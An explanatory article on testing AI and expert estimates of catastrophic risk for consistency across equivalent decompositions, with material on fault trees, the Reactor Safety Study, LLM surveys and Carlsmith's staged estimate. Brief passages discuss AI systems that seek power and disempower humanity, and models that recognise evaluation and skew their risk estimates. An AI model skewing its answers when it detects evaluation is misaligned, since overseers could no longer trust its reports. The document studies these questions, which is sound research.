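# Testing AI risk estimates for consistency across equivalent decompositions of a catastrophe

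## What is being tested, and why not simply check the estimate?

A risk estimator is an AI system asked to state the probability of a harmful event, which may be as large as a disaster that kills millions of people. The person asking usually can't look up the true probability, but testing for consistency across equivalent decompositions can find errors without it. The tester asks for the probability of the catastrophe in a single question, then splits the same catastrophe into smaller questions (by stage, period or cause) and combines the answers using the rules of probability. If the single question and the smaller questions describe the same event but give different probabilities, at least one of the answers is wrong.

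The top event is the catastrophe in question. Its definition needs a threshold of harm and an end date, because "an AI disaster" without them could mean almost anything. A decomposition is a set of smaller questions with a rule for combining the answers into a probability of the top event. Two decompositions are equivalent when they must, by logic alone, give the same probability. The direct answer is the estimator's response to a single question about the top event, and the recombined answer is the probability the tester computes from the estimator's answers to the smaller questions.

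### Why outcomes cannot settle the matter

The usual way to grade a forecaster is to compare the forecasts with what happens. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Insurers check models of flood risk against flood records in much the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't work for AI catastrophes because they have not happened, the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented, and waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the estimate. Risk modellers have also begun to ask language models these questions in place of human experts, so the same problem now applies to AI systems' answers.

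Even waiting for the outcome would not help much. Suppose one estimator puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 6% and another puts it at 0.6%. If no catastrophe happens, the first had given that outcome a probability of 0.94 and the second 0.994. The ratio is about 1.06, so after ten years we would have almost no evidence about which estimate was better, even though they differ tenfold. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the higher estimate by ten to one, but it comes too late to be of much use.

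Reactor engineers had the same problem fifty years ago. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, had to estimate the risk of a reactor accident rather than measure it, because no American commercial plant had yet had one that released much radioactivity. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The operating record at the time was about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record was consistent with the estimate, but it was also consistent with a risk ten times higher. At 1 in 2,000, the chance of 200 reactor-years without a melt would still have been about 90%.

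### Checking the answers against one another

The alternative is to compare the estimator's answers with each other. For AI systems whose answers nobody can grade, the idea goes back to *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). In its football example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. Someone who knows nothing about football can tell that a model that answers 50% and 40% has made a mistake.

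The general form has two parts. Some relation holds between the questions, and it guarantees that another relation holds between the true answers. The tester searches for questions where the model's answers break the guaranteed relation. One such case is enough to prove that the model is wrong somewhere, though it does not reveal which answer is at fault. Fluri and colleagues place this within metamorphic testing, an older practice in software engineering: a programmer who cannot verify a single output of a program can still check that several runs of it stand in the right relation. (A routine for computing sines should return the same value for 30 degrees as for 150, whatever that value is.)

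They first tried it on chess, where engines already play far better than any human who could check their evaluations. With no pawns on the board and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet they found positions where doing so changed the winning chance estimated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, by as much as 69%. Such cases were rare, but even an amateur could recognise them as errors.

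No single outcome can refute an estimate of 6%, but we can check whether a set of estimates is coherent. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. If the set is incoherent, no distribution fits it, including the correct one, so at least one of the estimates differs from the correct probability.

One weakness of the World Cup check is that it tests only an inequality. A model passes if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 55% chance of surviving the group stage. But those answers imply that Argentina, once through the group, wins the tournament about 91% of the time (0.50 divided by 0.55), which no one who follows football would accept. Asking the model for that third probability directly exposes the problem. Testing with equivalent decompositions does this systematically, by including enough questions that the answers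 must satisfy an equation.

### The rules, and a catastrophe to practise on

One invented example will serve throughout. The top event, C, is that an AI-related disaster kills at least ten million people between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036. Let A be that an AI system able to cause such a disaster is in wide use, and B that the safeguards in force have a serious gap. The example stipulates that C requires both. The probabilities are:

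- P(A) = 0.5
- P(B given A) = 0.3
- P(C given A and B) = 0.4

These numbers are made up. They are easy to multiply, and they are nobody's estimate of anything.

The conditional probability P(B given A) is the probability of B, counting only the cases in which A holds. For example, say A holds in 500 of 1,000 equally likely futures. The safeguards have a serious gap in 30% of those 500, or 150. Disaster (C) follows in 40% of those 150, or 60, so P(C) = 60/1,000 = 0.06.

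That calculation is the chain rule. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a training text for American reactor inspectors and contractors, give it for any number of events; for three it reads

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Strictly, this is the probability that all three things happen. It equals P(C) only because C cannot happen without the other two.

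Each factor has to be conditional on everything before it. The handbook shows what goes wrong otherwise with an example in which two cards are drawn from a full deck without replacement. The chance of at least one ace is 0.149, and the chance of at least one king is the same. Multiplying the two gives 0.022 as the chance of drawing an ace and a king, but the correct figure is 0.012. The product is nearly twice too high because drawing an ace leaves only one other card that could be a king. Errors of this kind are common, since most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others.

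The law of total probability covers the situation where an event can come about in several ways. Start with a partition, a list of cases of which exactly one must hold. Multiply the probability of each case by the probability of the event in that case, and add up the results. In the example the cases are "A and B", "A without B" and "no A", with probabilities 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5. The chance of C is 0.4 in the first of these and zero in the others, so

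P(C) = (0.15 × 0.4) + (0.35 × 0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.06.

The zeros come from the stipulation. Suppose instead that a disaster had a 1% chance of happening even with sound safeguards. The middle term would then be 0.0035, the total would rise to 0.0635, and the three-factor product would no longer equal P(C). We could then learn nothing about the estimator from a gap between the direct and recombined answers, because the two sets of questions would be about different events.

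The card example also works as a small decomposition test. Vesely and colleagues get their 0.149 by adding the probabilities of three cases: ace then non-ace, non-ace then ace, and two aces. Subtracting the probability of drawing no ace, 48/52 × 47/51, from 1 also gives 0.149. Anyone who got different results from the two methods would know they had made a mistake, even without knowing the correct answer.

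### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers draw decompositions as trees, and there are two standard ways to grow one. An event tree runs forward from a cause. In a reactor the starting point might be a broken cooling pipe; the tree then branches according to whether the emergency cooling works, whether the containment building holds, and so on, until every path ends in some outcome. For the running example it starts with whether a dangerous system is in wide use:

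| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, serious gap, disaster | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.06 |
| A, serious gap, no disaster | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.09 |
| A, no serious gap | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.35 |
| No A | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The chain rule gives the probability of each path. The paths form a partition, so their probabilities sum to 1. By the law of total probability, the probability of disaster is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in disaster, and here there is only one such path.

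The term "top event" comes from fault trees, which analysts build by working backward. They start with the top event and work out what would have to be true for it to occur, then what would have to be true for each of those conditions, until they reach failures simple enough to estimate. Vesely and colleagues compare this to Sherlock Holmes starting with a crime and reconstructing what led to it. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate means that every condition below it must hold, and an OR gate means that at least one must. C would sit above an AND gate joining A, B and the further condition that a capable system and a gap in the safeguards actually lead to a disaster. B might sit above an OR gate, since safeguards can be missing, badly built or switched off.

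Fault trees and event trees both predate their most famous use, the *Reactor Safety Study*, which was the first to apply the two on a large scale. The nuclear industry took fault trees from the Minuteman missile programme, according to Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), after General Electric had spent more than a decade failing to work out reactor accident probabilities from a "chain of events". Event trees are a modified form of the decision trees that business analysts use, according to the study's appendix *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (NRC, 1975). Rasmussen's team used event trees to lay out thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. This let them estimate the chance of failure for a whole system that had never failed, using failure records for pumps, valves and operators.

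A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method in 1978 but found that the team had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the NRC's historian Tom Wellock, says that small coolant leaks and operator error both played a part in the accident, and that Rasmussen's team had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, judged some forty years later that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". If he is right, nobody could have learned that in 1975 by rechecking the multiplication.

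### Rewording, recombining and being right

One might want a risk estimator to have three properties that are easy to confuse: its answers stay the same when only the wording of a question changes, they agree across decompositions, and they are right.

An estimator might put P(C) at 0.02 however the question is phrased, but give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 for the three parts. Those multiply to 0.06, three times its direct answer. Paraphrasing the direct question would never reveal this inconsistency, because it does not produce estimates for the parts.

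Fluri and colleagues found some evidence that a model can be more consistent in one of these ways than in the other. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, with separate checks for paraphrase, negation (the chances of an event happening and not happening must sum to 1) and Bayes' rule. The Bayes check is similar to a decomposition test because it uses the two ways to compute P(A and B), as P(A)P(B|A) or as P(B)P(A|B). GPT-4 had strong violations on 12.5% of the paraphrase checks and 58.8% of the Bayes checks. These rates exaggerate the contrast, because the threshold for a strong violation was 0.2 in both cases but the Bayes score is a square root, so a gap of only 0.04 between the two products was enough.

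Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by instructing it to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. This cut its strong negation violations from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its Bayes violations did not improve significantly. They tested only one prompt on two old models, and they treat the result as a small piece of evidence. Still, it is a reason to test agreement across decompositions directly instead of inferring it from good results on an easier check.

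A coherent estimate can still be wrong. An estimator that gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 for the parts and 0.06 for the whole is coherent, and so is one that gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.06 for the parts and 0.0006 for the whole. Both would pass a consistency test, but their estimates for the whole differ by a factor of a hundred, so at most one of them is right. Whether coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate is an empirical question.

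Reactor engineering has also produced estimates that were coherent but badly wrong. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year, figures that Bartel describes as impossibly optimistic. Vesely and colleagues explain that such numbers arise when the analyst correctly multiplies small probabilities, but only for the failures included in the analysis, while the system fails far more often in some way that nobody considered. Comparing equivalent decompositions does not catch this error, because an estimator that has overlooked a route to disaster will leave it out of both the direct estimate and the parts, and the two will agree.

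## How do AI systems and experts estimate catastrophic risk today?

A consistency test requires the same estimator to give both a direct estimate of a catastrophe's probability and estimates for each part of a decomposition. Recent work on AI risk usually collects only one of these. Surveys collect estimates for the whole catastrophe, while risk models use estimates for the individual steps, which a computer then combines.

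### One question, 241 models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each model also gave a 90% confidence range for the probability, picked the most likely primary cause from a list of four, and wrote a short explanation. Kauk tested each model at every reasoning setting it offered, from none to maximum, and ran each query five times without web access. The 3,330 calls cost about $35.

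At default settings the median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, but their middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. More expensive models gave higher answers, with Kauk's fitted curve rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Newer models' answers were closer together but no higher. Extra reasoning hardly changed the best estimate, though the maximum setting raised the top of the stated range by 2.7 percentage points compared with medium effort.

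Most answers (88%) named loss of control over AI as the cause. Another 10% named competitive pressure between developers or states, 1% named organisational failures, and almost none named malicious use.

None of this shows whether the 10% would match an estimate built from the parts of the catastrophe, because neither paraphrasing the direct question nor asking it five times produces estimates for those parts. Repetition measures noise, and there was a fair amount of it. Only about 54% of the variation in single answers came from differences between models and settings, and the rest came from differences between runs.

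Agreement between models is also weak evidence for their estimates. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments because the training data may well include the published polls. A model can repeat a remembered total without estimating the parts, and in Kauk's data it would look the same as a model that had worked the total out.

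The question about causes comes closest to a decomposition, but its answers are labels, and a decomposition needs probabilities. If exactly one of the four causes must be the primary one, the most likely cause accounts for at least a quarter of the total probability. So if a model answers 10% and names loss of control, its implied probability for that route is between 2.5% and 10%, which is a wide range. The near-zero figure for malicious use means that the models almost never ranked it first, not that they rated it impossible.

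Kauk used one English prompt and suggests varying the wording, language and context next. The researchers' survey had already included some of this variation for human respondents.

### The same question in other words

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They varied many of the questions on purpose and gave the versions to different random groups. The comparisons that bear on coherence are these:

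| Comparison | Result | What coherence requires | Did the same people answer both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI advances, or specifically from inability to control AI | Medians 5% and 10% | The second is no higher | No |
| Extinction from AI advances at any time, or within 100 years | Medians 5% and 5% | The second is no higher | No |
| Time until a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks, asked by fixed probabilities or by fixed years | 17 and 34 years | The two are equal | No |
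| Year with a 50% chance that AI can do all tasks, or all occupations | 2047 and 2116 | The second is no later, if occupations consist of tasks | No |
| Probability of a milestone by successive dates | 196 people gave probabilities that fell | The probability never falls | Yes |

Only the last row records strict violations. If something has a 40% chance of happening within ten years, it has at least a 40% chance of happening within twenty, so anyone who gives a lower number for twenty years has contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues treated such answers as errors and removed them before the analysis, so the headline results exclude the most obviously incoherent answers. Seven of the 196 gave probabilities that added up to 100%. They may have thought they were supposed to give the chance for each separate period, in which case they misread the question but did not contradict themselves.

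The first row is weaker evidence, but it shouldn't be waved away. Extinction through loss of control is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so nobody can coherently give it the higher probability. No respondent saw both versions, and therefore nobody is on record as having done so. But suppose every researcher would have answered coherently if asked both. Then the median for loss of control, taken over all of them, could not exceed the median for the general question. Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of the same population, so a reversal points either to chance or to people who would have given an incoherent pair. Chance looks unlikely. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, and that gap is about 2.7 times its standard error. The 2022 edition of the survey had produced the same two medians. (Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is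 fair if all one wants is a rough level.)

The 100-year version passes. Its median equals the general one and its mean is lower, at 14.4%, as it should be.

Another comparison in the survey is closer to a decomposition. Participants divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The mean for that last category was 9%, well below the 14% to 19% from the three extinction questions, although a category that includes extinction should be at least as probable as extinction itself. Each participant answered the five-way question and one of the extinction questions. However, participants had to assume in the five-way question that human-level AI will exist, so the answers contradict each other only if AI-caused extinction is no less likely in that case and permanent disempowerment counts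 as extremely bad. Both assumptions seem safe.

The two ways of asking about timing are strictly equivalent, because anyone with a coherent view has a single curve that gives the probability of the milestone by each future year. Half of the respondents gave the years in which their curve would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the probabilities for three fixed dates. Yet answers to the second version put the 50% point twice as far away. Different people answered each version, so again the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys found a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate.

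The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. But only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, adds a third estimate, extrapolated from how far respondents said their own area had come towards human level. Its median was 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question about all tasks and 93 for the one about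 occupations. One research area is not the same as all tasks, so these figures can differ even if every respondent is consistent.

### AI systems inside risk models

Risk models build an overall estimate from estimates of its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often a harmful chain of events begins by the probability that it runs to the end and the harm if it does. Most of its authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success at each step and the damage, first without AI and then with AI systems of increasing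 ability. A simulation repeatedly draws values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage in dollars.

A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part covered one scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to simulate five experts, each prompted with a different professional background. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

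On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. Even when estimates of each factor agree closely, the totals can differ widely, because errors in the same direction compound. If ten factors are each 6% too low, their product is 46% too low.

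For some quantities, the simulated experts also gave lower estimates when the AI system could complete harder tasks. Each prompt described a hypothetical system by the hardest benchmark task it could complete, and stated that it could complete all the easier ones too, so a more capable system should not make an attacker less dangerous. The human experts' total rose with each increase in task difficulty. Comparing estimates in this way is an inequality check like the one about Argentina and the World Cup, but it assumes that extra ability never hurts the attacker.

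Murray and colleagues offer several explanations. The simulated experts may have responded to how relevant a task seemed to the attack instead of how hard it was, or the ranking of the tasks may be wrong. The humans also saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give rising estimates. The human estimates had flaws too, as one was a third of the no-AI baseline, which that person had apparently ignored.

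Each expert estimated the chance of success at a step given only success at the previous step, whereas the chain rule conditions on all the earlier steps. The two methods give the same product if no step can succeed unless all those before it have, or if the steps before the previous one make no further difference. Otherwise the product is an approximation, so in a later consistency test, a gap between it and a direct estimate of the total could come from the approximation rather than from inconsistent estimates. No such gap can appear in this design, because the experts estimated only the individual steps and the simulation calculated the total.

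*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) extended the use of simulated experts to the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In this method, experts give estimates separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz gave all these roles to language models, typically with five experts on a panel. Since nobody can observe the quantities of interest, they looked for tests that any reliable estimator must pass. In one, they hid an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Panels running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, gave estimates that correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation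 turned negative on two of the three benchmarks, so the panels were evidently using the information they had.

They also reran three studies of human experts. For an earlier SaferAI study of how much AI helps attackers, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels were 16.6 points apart. For a study of ice sheets and sea level, the AI panels followed the human medians more closely at short horizons than at long ones. For the year 2300 under strong warming, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

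In the rerun of the earlier SaferAI study, the simulated estimates did rise steadily with task difficulty. Each simulated expert kept its conversation history and could refer to its previous answers, as the human experts could. That may partly explain the steady rise, though the models and questions also differed. Lorenz and Fritz write that a shared history makes related estimates more coherent but less independent than a fresh start does. This matters for a consistency test because an estimator with access to its earlier answers can make later ones fit them.

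One disagreement between the simulated and human experts arose because a question didn't explicitly state that it concerned only victims who pay. The briefing for the ransomware scenario said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The question was meant to be about the $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays. In a decomposition test, this misreading would look like incoherence. Once Lorenz and Fritz stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Claude Opus 4.1 started close to the median but rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the highest level.

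Asking five personas on one model is also closer to asking one estimator five times than to asking five experts. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points per task, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen the summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4.

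### No agreed structure

The SaferAI models are one way to break up a risk, and others would be just as defensible. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists, list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of which events depend on which) and two other formats, and report no consensus on which suits which kind of AI risk. Results are difficult to compare when two groups model the same scenario in different formats. Adding detail also creates more possible correlations to account for. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from 10 to 45.

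They respond by building several models of the same risk and comparing them, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Confidence in the estimates goes up if models with different assumptions give similar results, and any differences help to identify which assumptions matter most. Models that disagree about the expected damage may still rank the available safety measures in the same order, which may be all a decision-maker needs.

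Two risk models with different assumptions can disagree without either modeller having made a mistake, since the models may describe different events or different worlds. If estimates from equivalent decompositions disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

Convergence is also weaker evidence when one language model fills in all the structures, because its errors can enter all of them. Jackson and colleagues see a further circularity in using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI. As the systems become more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated, their estimates may become more prone to systematic bias, or may serve aims other than measuring the risk accurately.

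## Can the stages be put in another order without changing the answer?

The easiest way to get a second decomposition is to ask about the same stages in a different order. In the running example, the tester can start with either the dangerous AI system (A) or the gap in the safeguards (B). Both orders describe the same catastrophe, so the products must match.

This follows from the chain rule. "A and B and C" is the same event as "B and A and C", because it makes no difference in what order we list things that must all happen. The rule holds for any order we choose, so starting with B instead of A gives

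P(A and B and C) = P(B) × P(A given B) × P(C given A and B).

With k stages, there are k choices for the first question, k − 1 for the second, and so on, so there are k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Three stages have 6 orders and six have 720.

To work out the second order for the running example, we need one more invented number, the probability of a serious gap when no dangerous system is in wide use. Let it be 0.1. Among 1,000 equally likely futures, 500 have the dangerous system, and 150 of those have a gap. The other 500 add 50 more with a gap. So P(B) = 200/1,000 = 0.2, and P(A given B) = 150/200 = 0.75. Disaster still follows in 40% of the 150 futures with both, and

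0.2 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.06.

The new number affects P(B) and P(A given B) but cancels out of their product. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.1, P(B) would be 0.4 and P(A given B) would be 0.375, which still multiply to 0.15.

All six orders look like this:

| Order of questions | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| B, A, C | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
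| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.06 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| C, A, B | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| C, B, A | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

The 1s appear because C can't happen without A and B. Any stage that comes after the top event must have a probability of 1, so the last two rows are equivalent to the direct question. This means fewer than k! orders are useful.

Stages can also be merged or split. Merging A and B gives a single question, "How likely is it that a dangerous system is in wide use and the safeguards have a serious gap?" The answer is 0.15, and 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. A can also be split, since a system must be built before it can be in wide use. The two new stages are "someone builds such a system" and "it comes into wide use, given that someone has built it". If the first has probability 0.8, the second must have probability 0.625, because their product must be 0.5.

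### Each order needs its own questions

Reordering the stages requires the estimator to answer new questions. The first answer, about the safeguards, is now 0.2 instead of 0.3 because it includes futures without a dangerous system too. Multiplying the original factors in a different order, 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, also gives 0.06, but this tests nothing because the order of multiplication never changes the product.

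In some orders the estimator has to reason from an effect back to its cause. Suppose that gaps are more common when a dangerous system is in wide use because the rush to adopt it leaves little time for safeguards. Then P(B given A) runs from cause to effect and P(A given B) runs backward. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) / P(B) = 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75.

A common mistake is to give the forward probability when asked for the backward one. An estimator that did so here would answer 0.3 instead of 0.75, and its product would be 0.024. That is an inconsistency, but it may reflect the estimator's handling of backward inference more than its view of the risk. To separate the two, a tester can include some orders that run only from cause to effect.

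Some pairs of events have no obvious causal direction. Fluri and colleagues based one of their Bayes checks on the 2024 American presidential election, pairing a Republican win with a Republican majority in the popular vote. Both results depend on how people vote and neither causes the other, so neither order is more natural. GPT-4's rate of strong violations on the Bayes checks rose from 58.8% in the main run to 74.5% when the researchers allowed some randomness in its answers, although the average violation became slightly smaller. The number of violations above a threshold can evidently change a lot even when the underlying errors change little.

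The order of conditioning also doesn't have to match the order in time. A tester can ask, "Given that the safeguards have a serious gap in 2035, how likely is it that a dangerous system was in wide use by 2030?" But wording that implies a time order can change the event. "Once a dangerous system is in wide use, will the safeguards have a serious gap?" excludes a gap closed years before the system arrived, while "Will the safeguards have a serious gap at any time before 2037?" includes it. A tester who used the first wording in one order and the second in the other would be comparing two different events. Testers can avoid this by writing each stage as a complete statement with its own dates and using the same statement, word for word, in every order.

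The tester can also change the order of the questions on the page without changing the decomposition, because each question states its own conditions. For example, the question about C given A and B could come first and the question about A last. If the answers change, the estimator is responding to the layout, perhaps by anchoring on the first number it gave. Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes this effect.

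### Carlsmith's six stages

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a staged estimate that people still argue about. It covers the period up to 2070 and concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.

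| Stage | Probability, given all earlier stages | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
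| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the stages. A mismatch between the 2021 stages and the 2022 total does not show incoherence, since a person may change their mind between two dates. Carlsmith also described the 5% figure as unstable. It moved between about 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were most vivid, and putting low or high values into every stage gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

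Six stages can be put in 720 orders, but in most of them the answer to one stage settles a later one. Nearly all of humanity can't lose power to deployed APS systems unless somebody can build them, so stages 1, 4, 5 and 6 have to stay in that sequence to keep every question open. Stages 2 and 3 can go anywhere, which leaves 30 orders.

Carlsmith's appendix contains most of what we need to try one of these. It gives a shorter, three-stage version of the argument that drops the question about incentives and combines stages 4 to 6 into a single question. The answers are 65%, 35% and 20%. The 35% is the probability of stage 3 given only stage 1. It is lower than the 40% in the table because, as Carlsmith explains, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy when nobody has a strong incentive to build one.

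If stage 3 is put before stage 2, the chain rule requires 35% × P(stage 2 given 1 and 3) = 80% × 40%, so P(stage 2 given 1 and 3) must be about 91%. Carlsmith never stated that number, but it follows from the other three. They also imply that stage 3 would have a probability of only 15% without strong incentives. A tester could ask Carlsmith, or a model that had given the same answers, for either probability and check whether the reply was close to the implied value.

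The shorter version also allows a check on the total. It has one requirement fewer than the six-stage version, so its probability can't be lower. But its estimates multiply to 4.6% (65% × 35% × 20%), while those for the six stages multiply to 5.1%. This violation is trivial, because every estimate is a multiple of 5% and numbers that coarse can't be expected to agree to within half a percentage point. Carlsmith had tried to keep the versions consistent and found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful".

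### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for one way such estimates go wrong. His colleague Nate Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Soares points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each stage a probability of around 50%. The product of n stages then drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the stages are about, which is 12.5% for three stages and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it reflects the format more than the evidence.

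Soares uses the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver gave him a 50% chance of clearing each hurdle, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination.

The deeper part of the objection is that the stages are correlated. Soares argues that if the first few unlikely stages have happened, a common force has probably been driving them, and it will make the later stages likely too. Suppose, as an invented example, that institutions are equally likely to be careless or careful, and that each of six stages has a 90% chance if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. Taken alone, each stage has a probability of 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But once the first stage has happened, the institutions are probably careless. The second stage then has a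 probability of 82%, the third 89%, and the rest nearly 90%. The correct product is 27%, seventeen times higher.

The chain rule is a theorem, so it still holds however many stages there are. If every factor is correct, the product is exactly the probability that all the stages happen. A staged estimate of a catastrophe can therefore be too low for only two reasons. Either the estimator has treated an optional stage as necessary, or at least one factor is too low given its conditions. The careless and careful worlds are an example of the second error, and so is a general reluctance to give probabilities as high as 95%.

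Carlsmith had raised both problems in the original report and, in replying to Soares, defended the use of stages on the grounds that some events do require many things to go a certain way. It is very unlikely that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery, and an estimator who didn't break this event into parts might miss how unlikely it is. Reducing an argument to one or two stages can hide requirements, just as a long list can exaggerate them. That seems right, so we can't tell from the number of stages alone whether an estimate is too low.

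Soares tried the comparison on the spot, giving the three stages 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%. Soares predicted that the six-stage version would come out lower, then gave its stages 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a product of 69%. Soares put strong incentives at 100%, so leaving that stage out should have made no difference and the two totals should match. The gap is in the direction we would expect if the objection is right, but it is weak evidence because the estimates were quick guesses to the nearest 5% by someone who expected the result, and rounding alone could account for the difference.

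### Finding out which error it is

Reordering the stages is bad at detecting the most extreme form of weak conditioning, in which an estimator ignores every condition about A when asked about B, and the reverse. Suppose such an estimator gives 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B in either order. With 0.4 for the last stage, both products are 0.04, so it passes the test. Its answers are also coherent, because A and B could be unrelated. To catch it, the tester needs a question in which A and B occur together.

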